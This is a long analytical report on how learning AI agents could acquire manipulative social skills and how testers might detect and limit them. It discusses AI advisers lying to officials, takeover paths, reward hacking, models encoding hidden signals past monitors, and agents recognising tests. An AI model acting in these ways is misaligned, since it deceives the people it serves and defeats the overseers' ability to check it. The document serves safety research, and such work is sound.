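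*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, supports its claim with the example of an imaginary politician who has an AI adviser. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about a bill, and the mistake cost the state $40 million. The AI now tries to convince the politician that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. The chief of staff has noticed that the human adviser is often away, and a think tank report that the AI wrote shows that the human adviser's past suggestions were bad. When the politician asks for evidence against this view, the AI supplies the weakest arguments it can find.

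According to the post, an AI wouldn't need to be able to convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, because a false claim about a colleague is no stranger than many true claims the AI has made before.

A rough calculation shows how an AI adviser could hide a lie among its honest mistakes. An adviser that makes 500 recommendations a year and is right 98 per cent of the time will make ten honest mistakes. If the politician checks one recommendation in 20 at random, a single lie has a 95 per cent chance of going unchecked. Even if the politician catches it, it will look like another honest mistake.

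Access to such people may not be hard to get. In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the model Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network and that leading models would soon be on every classified and unclassified network in the department. Legislators' staff already use AI to summarise bills and prepare for debates.

On the other side, *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that people should be hard to manipulate. Ancestors who were easy to fool would have lost out to those who were not, so evolution should have left few simple tricks that work. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite enormous spending to change their minds. Researchers have since measured large shifts in opinion, but these came from single open conversations and mostly faded within months.

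The same post makes an exception for long contact with something a person trusts, which might influence opinions about as much as an opinionated spouse does. In what it called "very made-up numbers", it gave a 30 per cent chance that assistants with this much influence would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and 15 per cent to AI that could win people's trust even after they had heard that it might be lying. The studies of short conversations are therefore a poor guide to how an agent could influence a minister who reads its briefing every day for three years.

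Rivals are another limit, because a lie that helps one politician gives opponents, who have their own advisers, a reason to expose it. AI can also help detect lies. Anthropic had agents make decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the weakest models fell to 62 per cent, but Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent, apparently because it detected contradictions between the reports.

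*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that rival AIs may not reliably expose each other's lies, because they must be both willing and able to do so. A politician who hears two AI advisers disagree may also just trust the one with the better record.

Political rivalry seems likely to protect people well where the rivals' interests differ, such as on taxes or who should be minister, but it may protect them poorly on how much freedom to give agents. Government and opposition could both be taking advice from copies of the same model, and Anthropic's experiments suggest the copies would tend to give the same advice.

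### Whether institutions respond in time

Kapoor and colleagues think that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that adoption lags far behind invention where mistakes are dangerous, largely for safety reasons. If they are right, ministries and armies would be among the last to rely on agents, and by then people would have seen how agents behave in purchasing departments.

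Institutions' slow adoption of AI is a good reason to expect a slow start. But an official can ask a chatbot for advice long before the ministry approves one, so AI can influence decisions before it is formally adopted. Institutions that adopt AI slowly are also slow to respond to its problems. If a health ministry needs six years to adopt purchasing agents, it may need several more to write rules about what the agents may learn, and they would keep learning in the meantime.

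Kapoor and colleagues regard existing institutions as an important source of stability but think they need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected part of society's defences. Their view is therefore compatible with the fourth premise, which could come true if the reforms don't happen.

Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic because they think the pressures reinforce each other. For example, voters might ask the state to protect jobs that agents threaten, but companies that profit from the agents can spend some of that profit on changing both the law and voters' minds. However, turnover in government makes lasting influence harder. Ministers lose office and civil servants change posts, so an agent that has spent two years winning over a head of department has to start again with the next one, unless the successor takes over the agent with the job.

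### Whether people could reverse it

People can reverse most bad decisions. The hospitals can dismiss their agent, and a country can repeal a law. For now, every agent also runs on computers whose owners can turn them off. The fifth premise therefore holds only if people cannot use these remedies or no longer want to.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* suggests asking how few groups a coalition would have to win over to block every path to recovery. States have long divided their armed forces so that no one commander controls them all. A similar division helps with AI only if no single coalition can block every path. Suppose a country could regain control through a court order that the police enforce, a vote in parliament that the army respects, or engineers who shut down a data centre. If the paths have nobody in common, a coalition must win over at least three groups to block them all. If the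 police, the army and the data centre all depend on agents from one provider, control of that provider may be enough. Mathematicians call the smallest set of groups that can block every path a minimum hitting set. The smaller this set is, the more plausible the fifth premise becomes.

On this measure, a takeover by a small group looks most likely to last, provided that AI has replaced many of the people who could refuse to take part. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police officers can disobey orders, and that even dictators have had to keep enough of them loyal. The leaders of such a takeover would instead depend on their AI agents and on whoever provides those agents, so a takeover by people could turn into one by agents.

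Gradual dependence can be reversed at every step, but doing so becomes more expensive over time. In the agent's first year, the hospitals could replace it with the staff who used to do the work. By the tenth, they would have to hire and train new people while renegotiating every contract, and competitors who kept their agents would have lower costs throughout. Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible". That seems too strong for one industry or even one country, since others could help it recover, but it seems more plausible if every country has made the same change.

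### Whether the need for live practice protects people

Reed and Cotra would both welcome a need for live practice, which Reed expects to be "laborious, painful and expensive". An agent that needed such practice could not become a master politician inside a data centre and take everyone by surprise. It would have to start with small matters, make mistakes in front of people and improve over years, much as a human politician does. Its early mistakes would also warn people while agents were still weak. Reed describes spending weeks planning a strategy for a complicated board game that failed within minutes against real opponents, and expects an AI fresh from the laboratory to do about as badly.

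This argument is right about an agent that works alone. It is weaker when copies of an agent pool what they learn, because the failures are spread across the copies. In the earlier example of 1,000 copies comparing two opening tactics, roughly 9,600 negotiations would fail in two days, but each copy would have only about ten of those failures. If one failure in 1,000 led to a complaint that an expert would recognise as a warning, there would be about ten such complaints, probably at ten different organisations, and each would look like a complaint from one unhappy salesman.

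The practice would also look harmless. When the purchasing agent persuades four surgeons to accept the same glove, it learns how to find out what each one wants, whom to approach first and when to reveal that the others have agreed. An agent trying to loosen the rules on contract approvals would need the same skills. Nobody would see the glove project as preparation for that, and the agent would not have that aim at the time.

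How much this matters depends on how well social skills transfer from one setting to another. If they transfer poorly, as Reed believes, then negotiating over gloves does little to prepare an agent for national politics. It would have to practise on ministers and party leaders, and its blunders would be hard to miss because there are few such people and journalists watch them. If skills transfer well, the agent could enter national politics already competent, but it might also have learned much of what it needed in simulation, where testers could have found those skills before release.

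The dangerous case lies between these two and requires skills to transfer well from one group of real people to another but poorly from simulated people to real ones. The evidence from negotiation games and simulated people does not rule this out, and no published study seems to have measured how well skills learned on one group of real people transfer to another.

Early failures also help only if somebody recognises them. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic version of ChatGPT within three days, but hundreds of millions of people could see that change. When an agent fails to get a committee's rules changed, perhaps a dozen people know about it, and most of them have seen proposals fail before, so they may not recognise it as a warning.

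## Detecting that an agent has acquired a social skill

In December, the hospitals may want to know whether their purchasing agent has become better at getting its way with people since January. They cannot judge this from its results alone, because prices may have fallen for everyone and the manager may have been busier. They need to compare the agent with an earlier version on the same tasks.

### What to measure

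Testers can measure how much skill an agent has acquired by subtracting the score of the snapshot the developer released from the score of the agent's current snapshot. A snapshot is the exact state of the agent's weights and memory at one moment. Each score should be the best that testers can get from that snapshot with any instructions, so that an ability the agent already had at release but hadn't shown doesn't count as a gain.

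Testers must put equal effort into finding good prompts for the current snapshot and the released one. Suppose the agent has learned nothing, but testers try 50 prompts on the current snapshot and only 5 on the released one. If the prompts' true success rates vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of 50 will typically be 4.5 points above the average and the best of 5 about 2.3. The testers would then report a gain of about 2 points that doesn't exist.

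Negotiation has some reasonable measures. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, uses the share of talks that end in a deal, the number of rounds they take, and the share of the possible joint gain that the two sides achieve, before and after counting the cost of delay. An agent that had learned to frighten young sales staff might not change any of these scores, because intimidation would mainly affect how the gain is divided. Testers therefore also need to record the agent's own share of the gain and the tactics in its messages. Coalition building has no comparable set of measures, but one candidate is the number of departments that still support a plan six months after agreeing to it.

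### Comparing the agent with and without its memory

If the agent's weights are frozen, testers can run it once with its notes and once with an empty memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used this comparison to study whether office assistants become less safe as their memories fill up, for example by revealing one patient's details to another.

The first test used an assistant that worked through 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, in the months before its collapse. The assistant's unsafe replies increased, but so did those of an assistant without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. Hospitals that compared an agent's deals in January with those in December would have the same problem, because the negotiations might also have changed.

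The researchers rebuilt the assistant's memory as it stood after every 200 interactions and tested each version with the same 40 messages, without saving anything about them. They attributed an unsafe reply to the memory only if the assistant replied safely without it and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored there. In two simulated workplaces, the rate of such replies reached 30 to 50 per cent for memory systems that searched widely through old material, but often stayed between 10 and 20 per cent for one that favoured recent messages. These rates apply to the test messages, not to everyday use.

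The same method would work for bargaining if testers replaced the messages with offers from suppliers the agent had never met. But even an irrelevant memory can change how a model behaves, so testers should add a third version in which the agent has neutral notes. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents with no memory, neutral memory and biased memory, and counts only the difference between the last two. If the purchasing agent closed 50 per cent of test deals with an empty memory, 54 per cent with notes about delivery addresses and 61 per cent with its own notes, the content of its own notes would account for 7 percentage points of the increase rather than 11. In that study, even a small fraction of biased memories could have nearly the full effect, so deleting most of an agent's bad notes may achieve little.

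Testers can find out which note is responsible for a skill by removing the agent's notes one at a time. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a method that compares paired runs and scores how a particular memory changes the agent's next action and what follows from it. Testing one note at a time could miss a lesson the agent wrote down twice, because removing either copy alone would change nothing.

None of these comparisons is enough if the weights have changed too. Suppose the purchasing agent closes the following shares of its test deals:

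| | Empty memory | December's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as released | 40% | 46% |
| December's weights | 52% | 64% |

Emptying the December agent's memory lowers its score by 12 points, from 64 to 52, but its full gain since release is 24 points. On their own, the notes add 6 points and the new weights 12. The other 6 appear only when the agent has both, perhaps because training taught it to make better use of its notes. Filling in the top row requires the released weights, which the hospitals don't have, so the developer would have to keep them and run the test.

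### Testing what an agent could become

Comparing snapshots of an agent shows what it has learned only after the fact. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) call on evaluators to study what a learning system could become. They define a system's trajectory as the way its behavioural profile, meaning what it can do and what it tends to do, changes over time. Copies of an agent that are identical at release can follow different trajectories because they deal with different people.

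One proposal is for developers to run many copies of a system through long series of sessions in a closed test environment. Evaluators could script the sessions, have simulated users react to the system, or let it choose its own next step. At regular intervals, they would switch off its learning and test its abilities and tendencies. This would show which profiles of abilities and tendencies the system can develop, and how often.

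The developer would then use the results to train a second system, a monitor. It would predict how a copy's profile will change, given the copy's current state and the work it is about to do, and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction.

The purchasing agent's developer could run 50 copies through a simulated year, pausing each month to test how they bargain and how often they hide a risk from the manager. If the copies that worked for hurried managers began to hide risks in the sixth month, the developer would know which customers to watch. The copies need different histories for this to work. Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions*, argue that evaluators should make the same change to agents with different histories, because a change that is harmless to one may disrupt another. None of the 15 sets of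 tests they audited met all their conditions for such a comparison.

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge two obstacles. Small differences between copies might grow until forecasts fail, as they do with the weather. A system might also have a stable pattern of bad behaviour that no sandbox run reaches. Good runs can't rule out such a pattern, however many there are, though a single bad run would prove it exists. If 1 history in 100 leads to it, there is a 61 per cent chance that 50 runs will all miss it, while 1,000 copies in use would produce about ten cases.

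Another problem with the proposal is that the people in the sandbox are simulated. If Reed is right that agents must learn the most important social skills from real people, the sandbox will miss those skills. A trial at a few volunteer hospitals, with regular pauses for testing, would be more likely to detect them, but any harm from what the agent learned would fall on real suppliers.

Pacchiardi and colleagues present this as a programme for evaluators and have not built the full system. They cite one early example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes within a single session. They recommend starting with learning systems already in use, and starting there would also show how serious the obstacles are.

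### Reading what the agent has written

When an agent learns by writing notes, reviewers can read them. For example, *EvolveMAS* (2026) describes a system whose agents learn from earlier dealings. After simulated haggling over a price, the system stored general rules about bargaining and a profile of the other side, including how it responded to concrete terms. A person could check a few dozen such notes in an afternoon, but a developer with thousands of customers would need software.

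The best evidence that software can do this comes from *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026). They studied 1.53 million "agent skills" from the code-sharing site GitHub, which are files of reusable instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them. They looked for text that loosens human oversight, such as an instruction to go ahead without asking.

They used 36 word patterns to find 1.37 million candidate passages, most of them a sentence or a line long. They labelled about 2,100 by hand and used most of these to train a detector to label the rest. At their reported cost of 6 cents per 1,000 passages, running the detector on every candidate would cost about $80. It found loosening instructions in 5.8 per cent of the files, or about 88,000.

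Software has to read each passage in context, because "Push without confirmation" loosens oversight under the heading "Workflow" but tightens it under "Never". Results also depend on what the software is told to look for. Two existing scanners, built to find malicious or insecure files, caught at most 46 per cent of the instructions that loosened oversight, and most of their warnings were wrong. When Sanko and Tian instead prompted the language model behind those scanners with a question about oversight, it caught 61 per cent, and 71 per cent of its warnings were right. Few of the purchasing agent's notes will look malicious, so a reviewer should ask whether a note would reduce what the manager sees.

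Even so, a scan like this misses most of its targets. Sanko and Tian estimate that their word patterns matched only 32 per cent of loosening instructions, with a plausible range from 14 to 75 per cent. Their detector caught 61 per cent of those matches, so the whole process found roughly a fifth of all loosening instructions.

The files they studied were also easier to judge than an agent's private notes would be. People publish these files for others to use, and many state that the agent should skip a check. A private note such as "The pharmacist agrees faster at the end of a shift" mentions no check, so its date may reveal more than its wording. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) uses saved versions of such files to reconstruct how they changed, and the hospitals could keep a similar history of their agent's notes. If approvals rose in the week after the agent wrote the note about shifts,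 a reviewer would know to examine that note.

Reading a note also doesn't show whether the agent follows it or whether the note works. To find out, testers have to run the agent with and without the note. Researchers already test agent skills this way. According to *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), the SkillsBench benchmark compares agents with no skill files, agents with files chosen by people, and agents with files written by a model.

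### Looking inside the model

An agent that learns through changes to its weights may leave no notes to read. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking whether the mechanisms that make a model behave safely survive each update. Interpretability researchers try to identify such mechanisms in a model's internal activity. If they found 50 features that together make a model refuse harmful requests, a developer could check them after every batch of updates. This check would be quicker than testing thousands of prompts, and might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed.

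The Initiative acknowledges that the tools are not ready. Current methods describe a fixed model, and researchers have no mature way to follow a feature through a million updates.

Even good tools of this kind would be only partly useful for detecting social skill. They could show that the purchasing agent would still refuse to forge a supplier's quote. But an agent can get better at timing deadlines without losing any mechanism for refusing requests, because nobody has to ask it for anything it would refuse. If the agent learns only through notes, its weights don't change after release, so checking them for damage would find nothing, however much its behaviour had changed.

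### Asking people afterwards

The hospitals could ask suppliers and staff how the agent had treated them. Experiments on manipulation already include this step. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Akbulut and colleagues measured people's attitudes before and after a conversation, gave them a chance to act on their views, and then surveyed and debriefed them.

People can't reliably report influence they didn't notice, and that kind matters most in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account of manipulation. Suppliers may also complain about any buyer who gets a low price, or praise a customer they want to keep.

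Questions about facts would work better than questions about feelings. A reviewer could ask a saleswoman whether she had believed that another company was bidding, and compare her answer with the hospitals' records. If she had believed it but there was no other bidder, the agent may have misled her, whether or not she felt pressured. The reviewer could also ask the manager to name the main risk in a deal approved the day before. If the manager could do this for most deals in January but few in December, the reviewer would check the agent's summaries first. The agent must not see these answers, or it could learn from them too.

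### A frozen copy as a control group

The hospitals could also keep a copy of the agent frozen at release and give it a randomly chosen share of the work. Prices, staffing and the manager's mood would then affect both versions alike, so a lasting difference in their results would probably come from what the current agent had learned. The comparison uses real work, so there is no separate test for the agent to recognise.

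The main cost is time. Suppose the manager approves 90 per cent of the current agent's proposals and 84 per cent of the frozen copy's. By the usual standards, the number of proposals needed from each is

7.85 × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.16] / (0.90 − 0.84)²

or about 490. An agent that made 400 proposals a year would need almost two and a half years to produce 980 in total. Ten customers of that size could do it in three months if they combined their results. Giving the frozen copy only a tenth of the work would disrupt the hospitals less, but they would then need about 3,150 proposals in total, which would take one customer nearly eight years.

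As in the earlier example, a rise in approvals from 84 to 90 per cent would not show whether the agent's work had improved or the agent had only become more persuasive. To find out, the hospitals need a blind audit, in which someone judges each proposal without knowing which version of the agent wrote it or whether the manager approved it. The auditor should work from the contract and market prices, because the agent's summary might be misleading.

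The audit can also detect weakened oversight sooner than comparing approval rates can. If the manager wrongly approves 20 per cent of the frozen copy's bad proposals and 50 per cent of the current agent's, the hospitals need about 36 bad proposals from each to detect the difference. If a fifth of all proposals are bad, that means reviewing about 180 proposals from each version, less than half the number needed to compare approval rates. These figures assume that the auditor can reliably recognise a bad deal. Someone also has to pay for hundreds of careful reviews.

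The two versions also affect each other's results. A supplier who has caught the current agent bluffing will be wary of the frozen copy too, and a manager who has come to trust short summaries will trust them from both. The comparison could therefore understate what the agent has learned. The hospitals could reduce this problem by assigning each supplier to only one version, but they would then need more deals, because deals with the same supplier tend to resemble each other. Their one manager would also still receive summaries from both versions.

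The frozen copy will also fall behind for ordinary reasons, such as having no record of a change to the finance department's forms. Testers can give it the facts it needs and withhold the tactics, but the two can be hard to tell apart, as in many of the agent's notes. Comparing averages can also miss harm to a small group, such as the 2 per cent of users whom the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment had learned to target.

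### Why tests may miss the skill

An agent could recognise any staged test. The Initiative suggests that a learning model might learn to be more cautious when questions are formal and systematic, without anyone intending it. This would distort the measure of acquired skill, because the released snapshot would not have learned the same caution. If the agent had gained 12 points at bargaining but did 10 points worse when suppliers seemed staged, testers would see a gain of 2 points.

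Asking the agent what it has learned may not help much either. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested programming agents that could expose passwords by following their own old notes, and none ever flagged the unsafe behaviour. More capable models may also be better at hiding what they do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing covert tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

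Long relationships are hard to stage. An invented supplier would need products, a trading history and staff who answered emails for a year. In a real relationship, testers can copy the agent as it was at an earlier point and try a different tactic with each copy, but the supplier's salesperson will remember the first tactic they tried.

Testing on real people also has ethical limits. To measure how well an agent manipulates people, researchers have to let it try. Participants in an experiment can consent beforehand and be debriefed afterwards. A hospital's suppliers have not consented, and telling them about the test in advance would change how they behaved. Debriefing a head of department after a year might also damage a working relationship that the hospital needs. Researchers should be most reluctant to test on people who are lonely, ill or in debt, although these people may be the easiest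 for an agent to learn to exploit.

### What companies test for now

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm can reasonably be expected to result. Google calls this threshold exploratory. It also treats manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to influence others, so the threshold is poorly suited to an agent that picks up manipulative habits on its own. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

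In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which had tracked it as one of four categories of risk. The company said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

xAI and Anthropic also covered manipulation in documents from 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic tests whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarizes the original version of the test, which takes place on a simulated social media platform where moderators and opponents push back. In one scenario, the model tries to discourage people from voting. To measure ability rather than willingness, Anthropic uses a version of the model with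 less training to refuse harmful requests.

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that the version of Mythos 5.1 it tested scored in the range the company associates with Tier 2 of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated targets and seemed too easy to show differences between strong models. That caution seems right, but the result means the test can no longer provide much reassurance.

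None of these policies or tests appears to cover what an agent learns from people after release. Anthropic's system card describes the final snapshot of the model before release, unless it states otherwise. Google assesses a model before its first release and checks later versions for new capabilities when a round of post-training ends. It also monitors models in use and may revise its assessment if something goes wrong. A purchasing agent that improved by writing notes would never go through another round of post-training, so under Google's procedure it might not be tested again until it had caused a problem.

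## Limiting what an agent can learn from people

Tests may miss a social skill that the purchasing agent has learned, or find it only after the agent has used it on people for months. The hospitals and the developer can also restrict the agent's learning by limiting how it may change, what earns it a reward, and whom it deals with. All of these limits have gaps, and most make the agent worse at its job.

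### Learning only through notes

The developer can freeze the agent's weights and let it learn only by writing notes in ordinary language, so that nobody has to search the weights for what it learned. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the LessWrong post discussed earlier, adds that a filter can then check what the agent retained as well as what it saw. In a year the agent might exchange 20,000 messages but keep only 300 notes, which one person could read in a day. The filter could reject any note about a person's weak points or how closely the manager reads.

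The agent would lose whatever skill it can't put into words. That loss could matter, since the trainee negotiators who improved most by watching experts were the least able to explain what they had learned. But according to the post, readable, limited updates could plausibly be enough to automate most office work, and only the hardest tasks, such as cancer research, might need unlimited changes to the weights. Buying gloves and pumps is office work, so the hospitals would probably lose little.

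This limit fails when a harmful lesson looks harmless in writing, as "Main points on page one" does. It also doesn't stop the developer from choosing between versions of the agent by their results. Text is also easy to copy. The post describes a scenario in which agents multiply by copying the files that define their personality and behaviour, which is much simpler than stealing a model's weights.

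### Resets and tested snapshots

The hospitals could also wipe the agent's memory every three months, so that it couldn't use in September what a salesman told it in March. But unless someone kept a list of approved facts for it, the agent would have to relearn each quarter that the finance department rejects forms without a cost code. It would also be less able to explain its past decisions. The LessWrong post argues that an honest agent can justify its actions better if it remembers them.

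Resets do little to limit what agents learn quickly, such as lessons that many copies of an agent can learn in days by pooling their results. Resets also don't change what people remember, so a supplier who has learned to give in to the agent will keep doing so, and the manager will still trust short summaries.

A developer can instead let a separate copy of the agent learn while the agent in use stays frozen. Once testers approve a snapshot of the learning copy, it replaces the agent in use. According to the LessWrong post, companies might work this way with their most capable learning agents, keeping them in-house and releasing snapshots as often as they can test them thoroughly. This restores the usual order of training, testing and release, but it delays improvements. If the developer takes a snapshot each month and tests it for two weeks, a lesson reaches the hospitals between two and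 six weeks after the copy learned it, which seems acceptable for most purchasing. The safety of each snapshot also depends on the quality of the tests, and hardly any tests exist for alliances that last for months.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a looser rule, under which an agent may keep learning in use as long as it stays within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Moving further away would automatically trigger new tests. The Initiative also suggests logging what the agent learns, and separating the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. It concedes that nobody has fully developed any of these ideas. In today's models, the same weights hold both the safety training and the abilities, so an update can damage one while improving the other.

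### A penalty for moving away from the tested model

Developers already have a way to measure how far a model has moved. When they train a language model on a reward, they commonly subtract a penalty for departing from the original. As Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write it, training then maximises

E[U(π)] − β D(π‖π₀)

Here E[U(π)] is the average reward of the trained model π, π₀ is the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence D is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the trained model's replies, where π and π₀ are the probabilities the two models assign to each reply. It is zero when the two models behave identically. A similar penalty kept Diplodocus close to human play.

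The penalty works well against broad drift, and it is infinite for any reply the original model would never give. But a language model assigns nearly every reply some small probability, and the size of the penalty doesn't depend on how much harm a reply does.

Suppose training changes the agent's behaviour in one of every 1,000 messages. In that message, the agent now always tells the manager that no other supplier can deliver in time. The original model gave this reply a probability of 0.001, so the divergence for the message is ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9. The other 999 messages are unchanged, so the average is only about 0.007 per message. The average would be about the same if training had only made the agent use one of two greetings in 56 per cent of its messages instead of 50. A developer who looks only at the average can't tell these changes apart, although the message about suppliers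 may decide a ten-year contract.

The penalty doesn't remove the incentive to make false claims either. When β is 0.1, switching to a false claim lowers the agent's reward by only about 0.7, as with the bluff in the earlier example. If an approved contract earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns nothing, a false claim that turns an almost certain rejection into an almost certain approval still raises the agent's total reward.

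*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar failure in a language model trained to play a teacher. The model's reward depended on how positive a simulated student's replies sounded, and it had a fixed divergence budget for the whole conversation. With a budget of 20, it learned to say nothing, and the student usually said nothing in return. Each empty reply scored a neutral 0.5 out of 1, and silence left room for many more replies. Switching to silence used a lot of the divergence budget, but staying silent used almost none. When another model compared transcripts, it preferred the original teacher 89 per cent of the time.

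When the same total budget was spread over a longer conversation, the teacher was silent at least as often, even though the average divergence was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to count the total divergence instead of the average. Limiting the total would be very restrictive for the purchasing agent. If it sends 20,000 messages a year, a budget small enough to prevent even one switch like the false claim about suppliers would also prevent it from raising its use of a greeting from 50 to 52 per cent.

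Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount, a model can earn an extremely high reward while barely diverging from the original model and being no more useful. The two reward models they tested did not seem to make such errors. A reward based on money saved might, because a few contracts are worth far more than all the rest. Capping the reward for any one deal would prevent this failure, but the agent would then have less incentive to do well on the largest contracts.

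*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the penalty slows training and may not improve results, and that the developers of some recent models have stopped using it on tasks that a fixed rule can score. The paper's alternative is to steer training away from narrow peaks, where a small change in the model would sharply reduce the reward, because such peaks are often errors in the reward. In mathematics exercises, this stopped a small model from fooling the model that graded it. But the paper's theory does not rule out errors that apply to a broad range of replies, and people's liking for flattery may be such an error.

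The penalty also applies only while a developer is training the weights, so it does nothing about an agent that learns by writing notes.

### Leaving people's reactions out of the reward

A developer could choose not to reward an agent for people's approval, votes or continued use. This removes the direct incentive to flatter people or single out those who are easiest to exploit. It seems better than cleaning up the training data afterwards, since some of Williams and colleagues' attempts at that only made the harm harder to detect. Giving up these rewards is harder for a chatbot's developer, because people's reactions are the most plentiful feedback and the easiest to collect, than for a purchasing agent's developer, because someone can check that agent's results.

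The developer still needs some other source of reward, and a model that acts as a judge can be fooled as well. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the scores of a judge that reasoned before grading. One of them learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that the request had supposedly broken, and add its own assessment that the refusal was appropriate. Another developer's model, judging a standard creative writing test, preferred the trained model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers trained without the divergence penalty because they had found that it did not improve performance.

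Keeping the manager's reactions out of the reward is also harder than it sounds. Suppose the developer ignores approvals and rewards the agent only for money saved on signed contracts. The agent can't sign a contract the manager has rejected, so it still gains by getting the manager to approve its proposals.

One solution is to base the reward on blind audits of a random sample of proposals, including those the manager rejected. The approval rate, given earlier as 1 − bc, depends on both b, the share of proposals that are bad, and c, the share of bad proposals that the manager catches. The auditor's score depends only on b, so the agent gains nothing from lowering c. Auditing one proposal in ten would mean 40 audits a year. The agent could still learn to mislead the auditor.

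An agent that learns by writing notes needs a different safeguard, because it reads the manager's replies whether or not they count towards a reward. The software could remove those replies before the agent writes its notes, so that the agent keeps no record of what the manager approved. Because some replies contain instructions the agent should remember, such as a request for shorter delivery times, the manager could put standing instructions in a separate file that the agent keeps.

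### Approving each step instead of rewarding the outcome

An agent can also learn to prepare people over many steps. In an earlier example, the agent asked a salesman in June how his year was going, then in September set a deadline two days before his quarter ended. Suppose the June question raises the chance of a concession worth 10 points from 20 to 50 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the question credit for the extra 3 points, because it maximises

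r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for later steps, and γ is a number up to 1 that can reduce the weight of later rewards.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that removes this credit. At each step, the agent maximises only r + a, where r is the immediate reward and a is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer judges this without seeing what the step leads to. The reward for the June question would then be only what a reviewer in June thought a friendly question was worth, and the September concession would add nothing to it. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

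The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, and then wrote poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it received a lower reward but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications, then decided on them using only its summaries. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's, although the figures were identical. With MONA, changing the applicant's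 nationality did not affect the model's decisions.

The last setting was a simple computer game in which an agent had to push one box into a hole but could earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from DeepMind's released data, that the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of games with ordinary training. With MONA it never cheated, and it did as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

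That version of MONA used a perfect overseer. Heath also tried overseers that learned from examples which moves to approve. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. An agent that fails this often has little chance to cheat, so the result doesn't show that MONA is safe with an imperfect overseer. Heath also trained for a few thousand steps at most, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once.

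The method also stops working if approval depends on outcomes. In the loan setting, the researchers based approval of a summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made. The model learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, and the cheating returned. In the hospital case, a reviewer who approved the June question after seeing September's low price would bring the problem back.

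MONA is a weaker remedy for manipulation than these results suggest. Farquhar and colleagues say it doesn't help with cheating that takes a single step, such as flattery. With the September deadline, the agent could earn its full reward in one message. The method is therefore better at stopping an agent from gradually preparing people than from pressuring them in the moment. The agent would also still have an incentive to mislead whoever approves its steps, and that person's judgement now counts for more.

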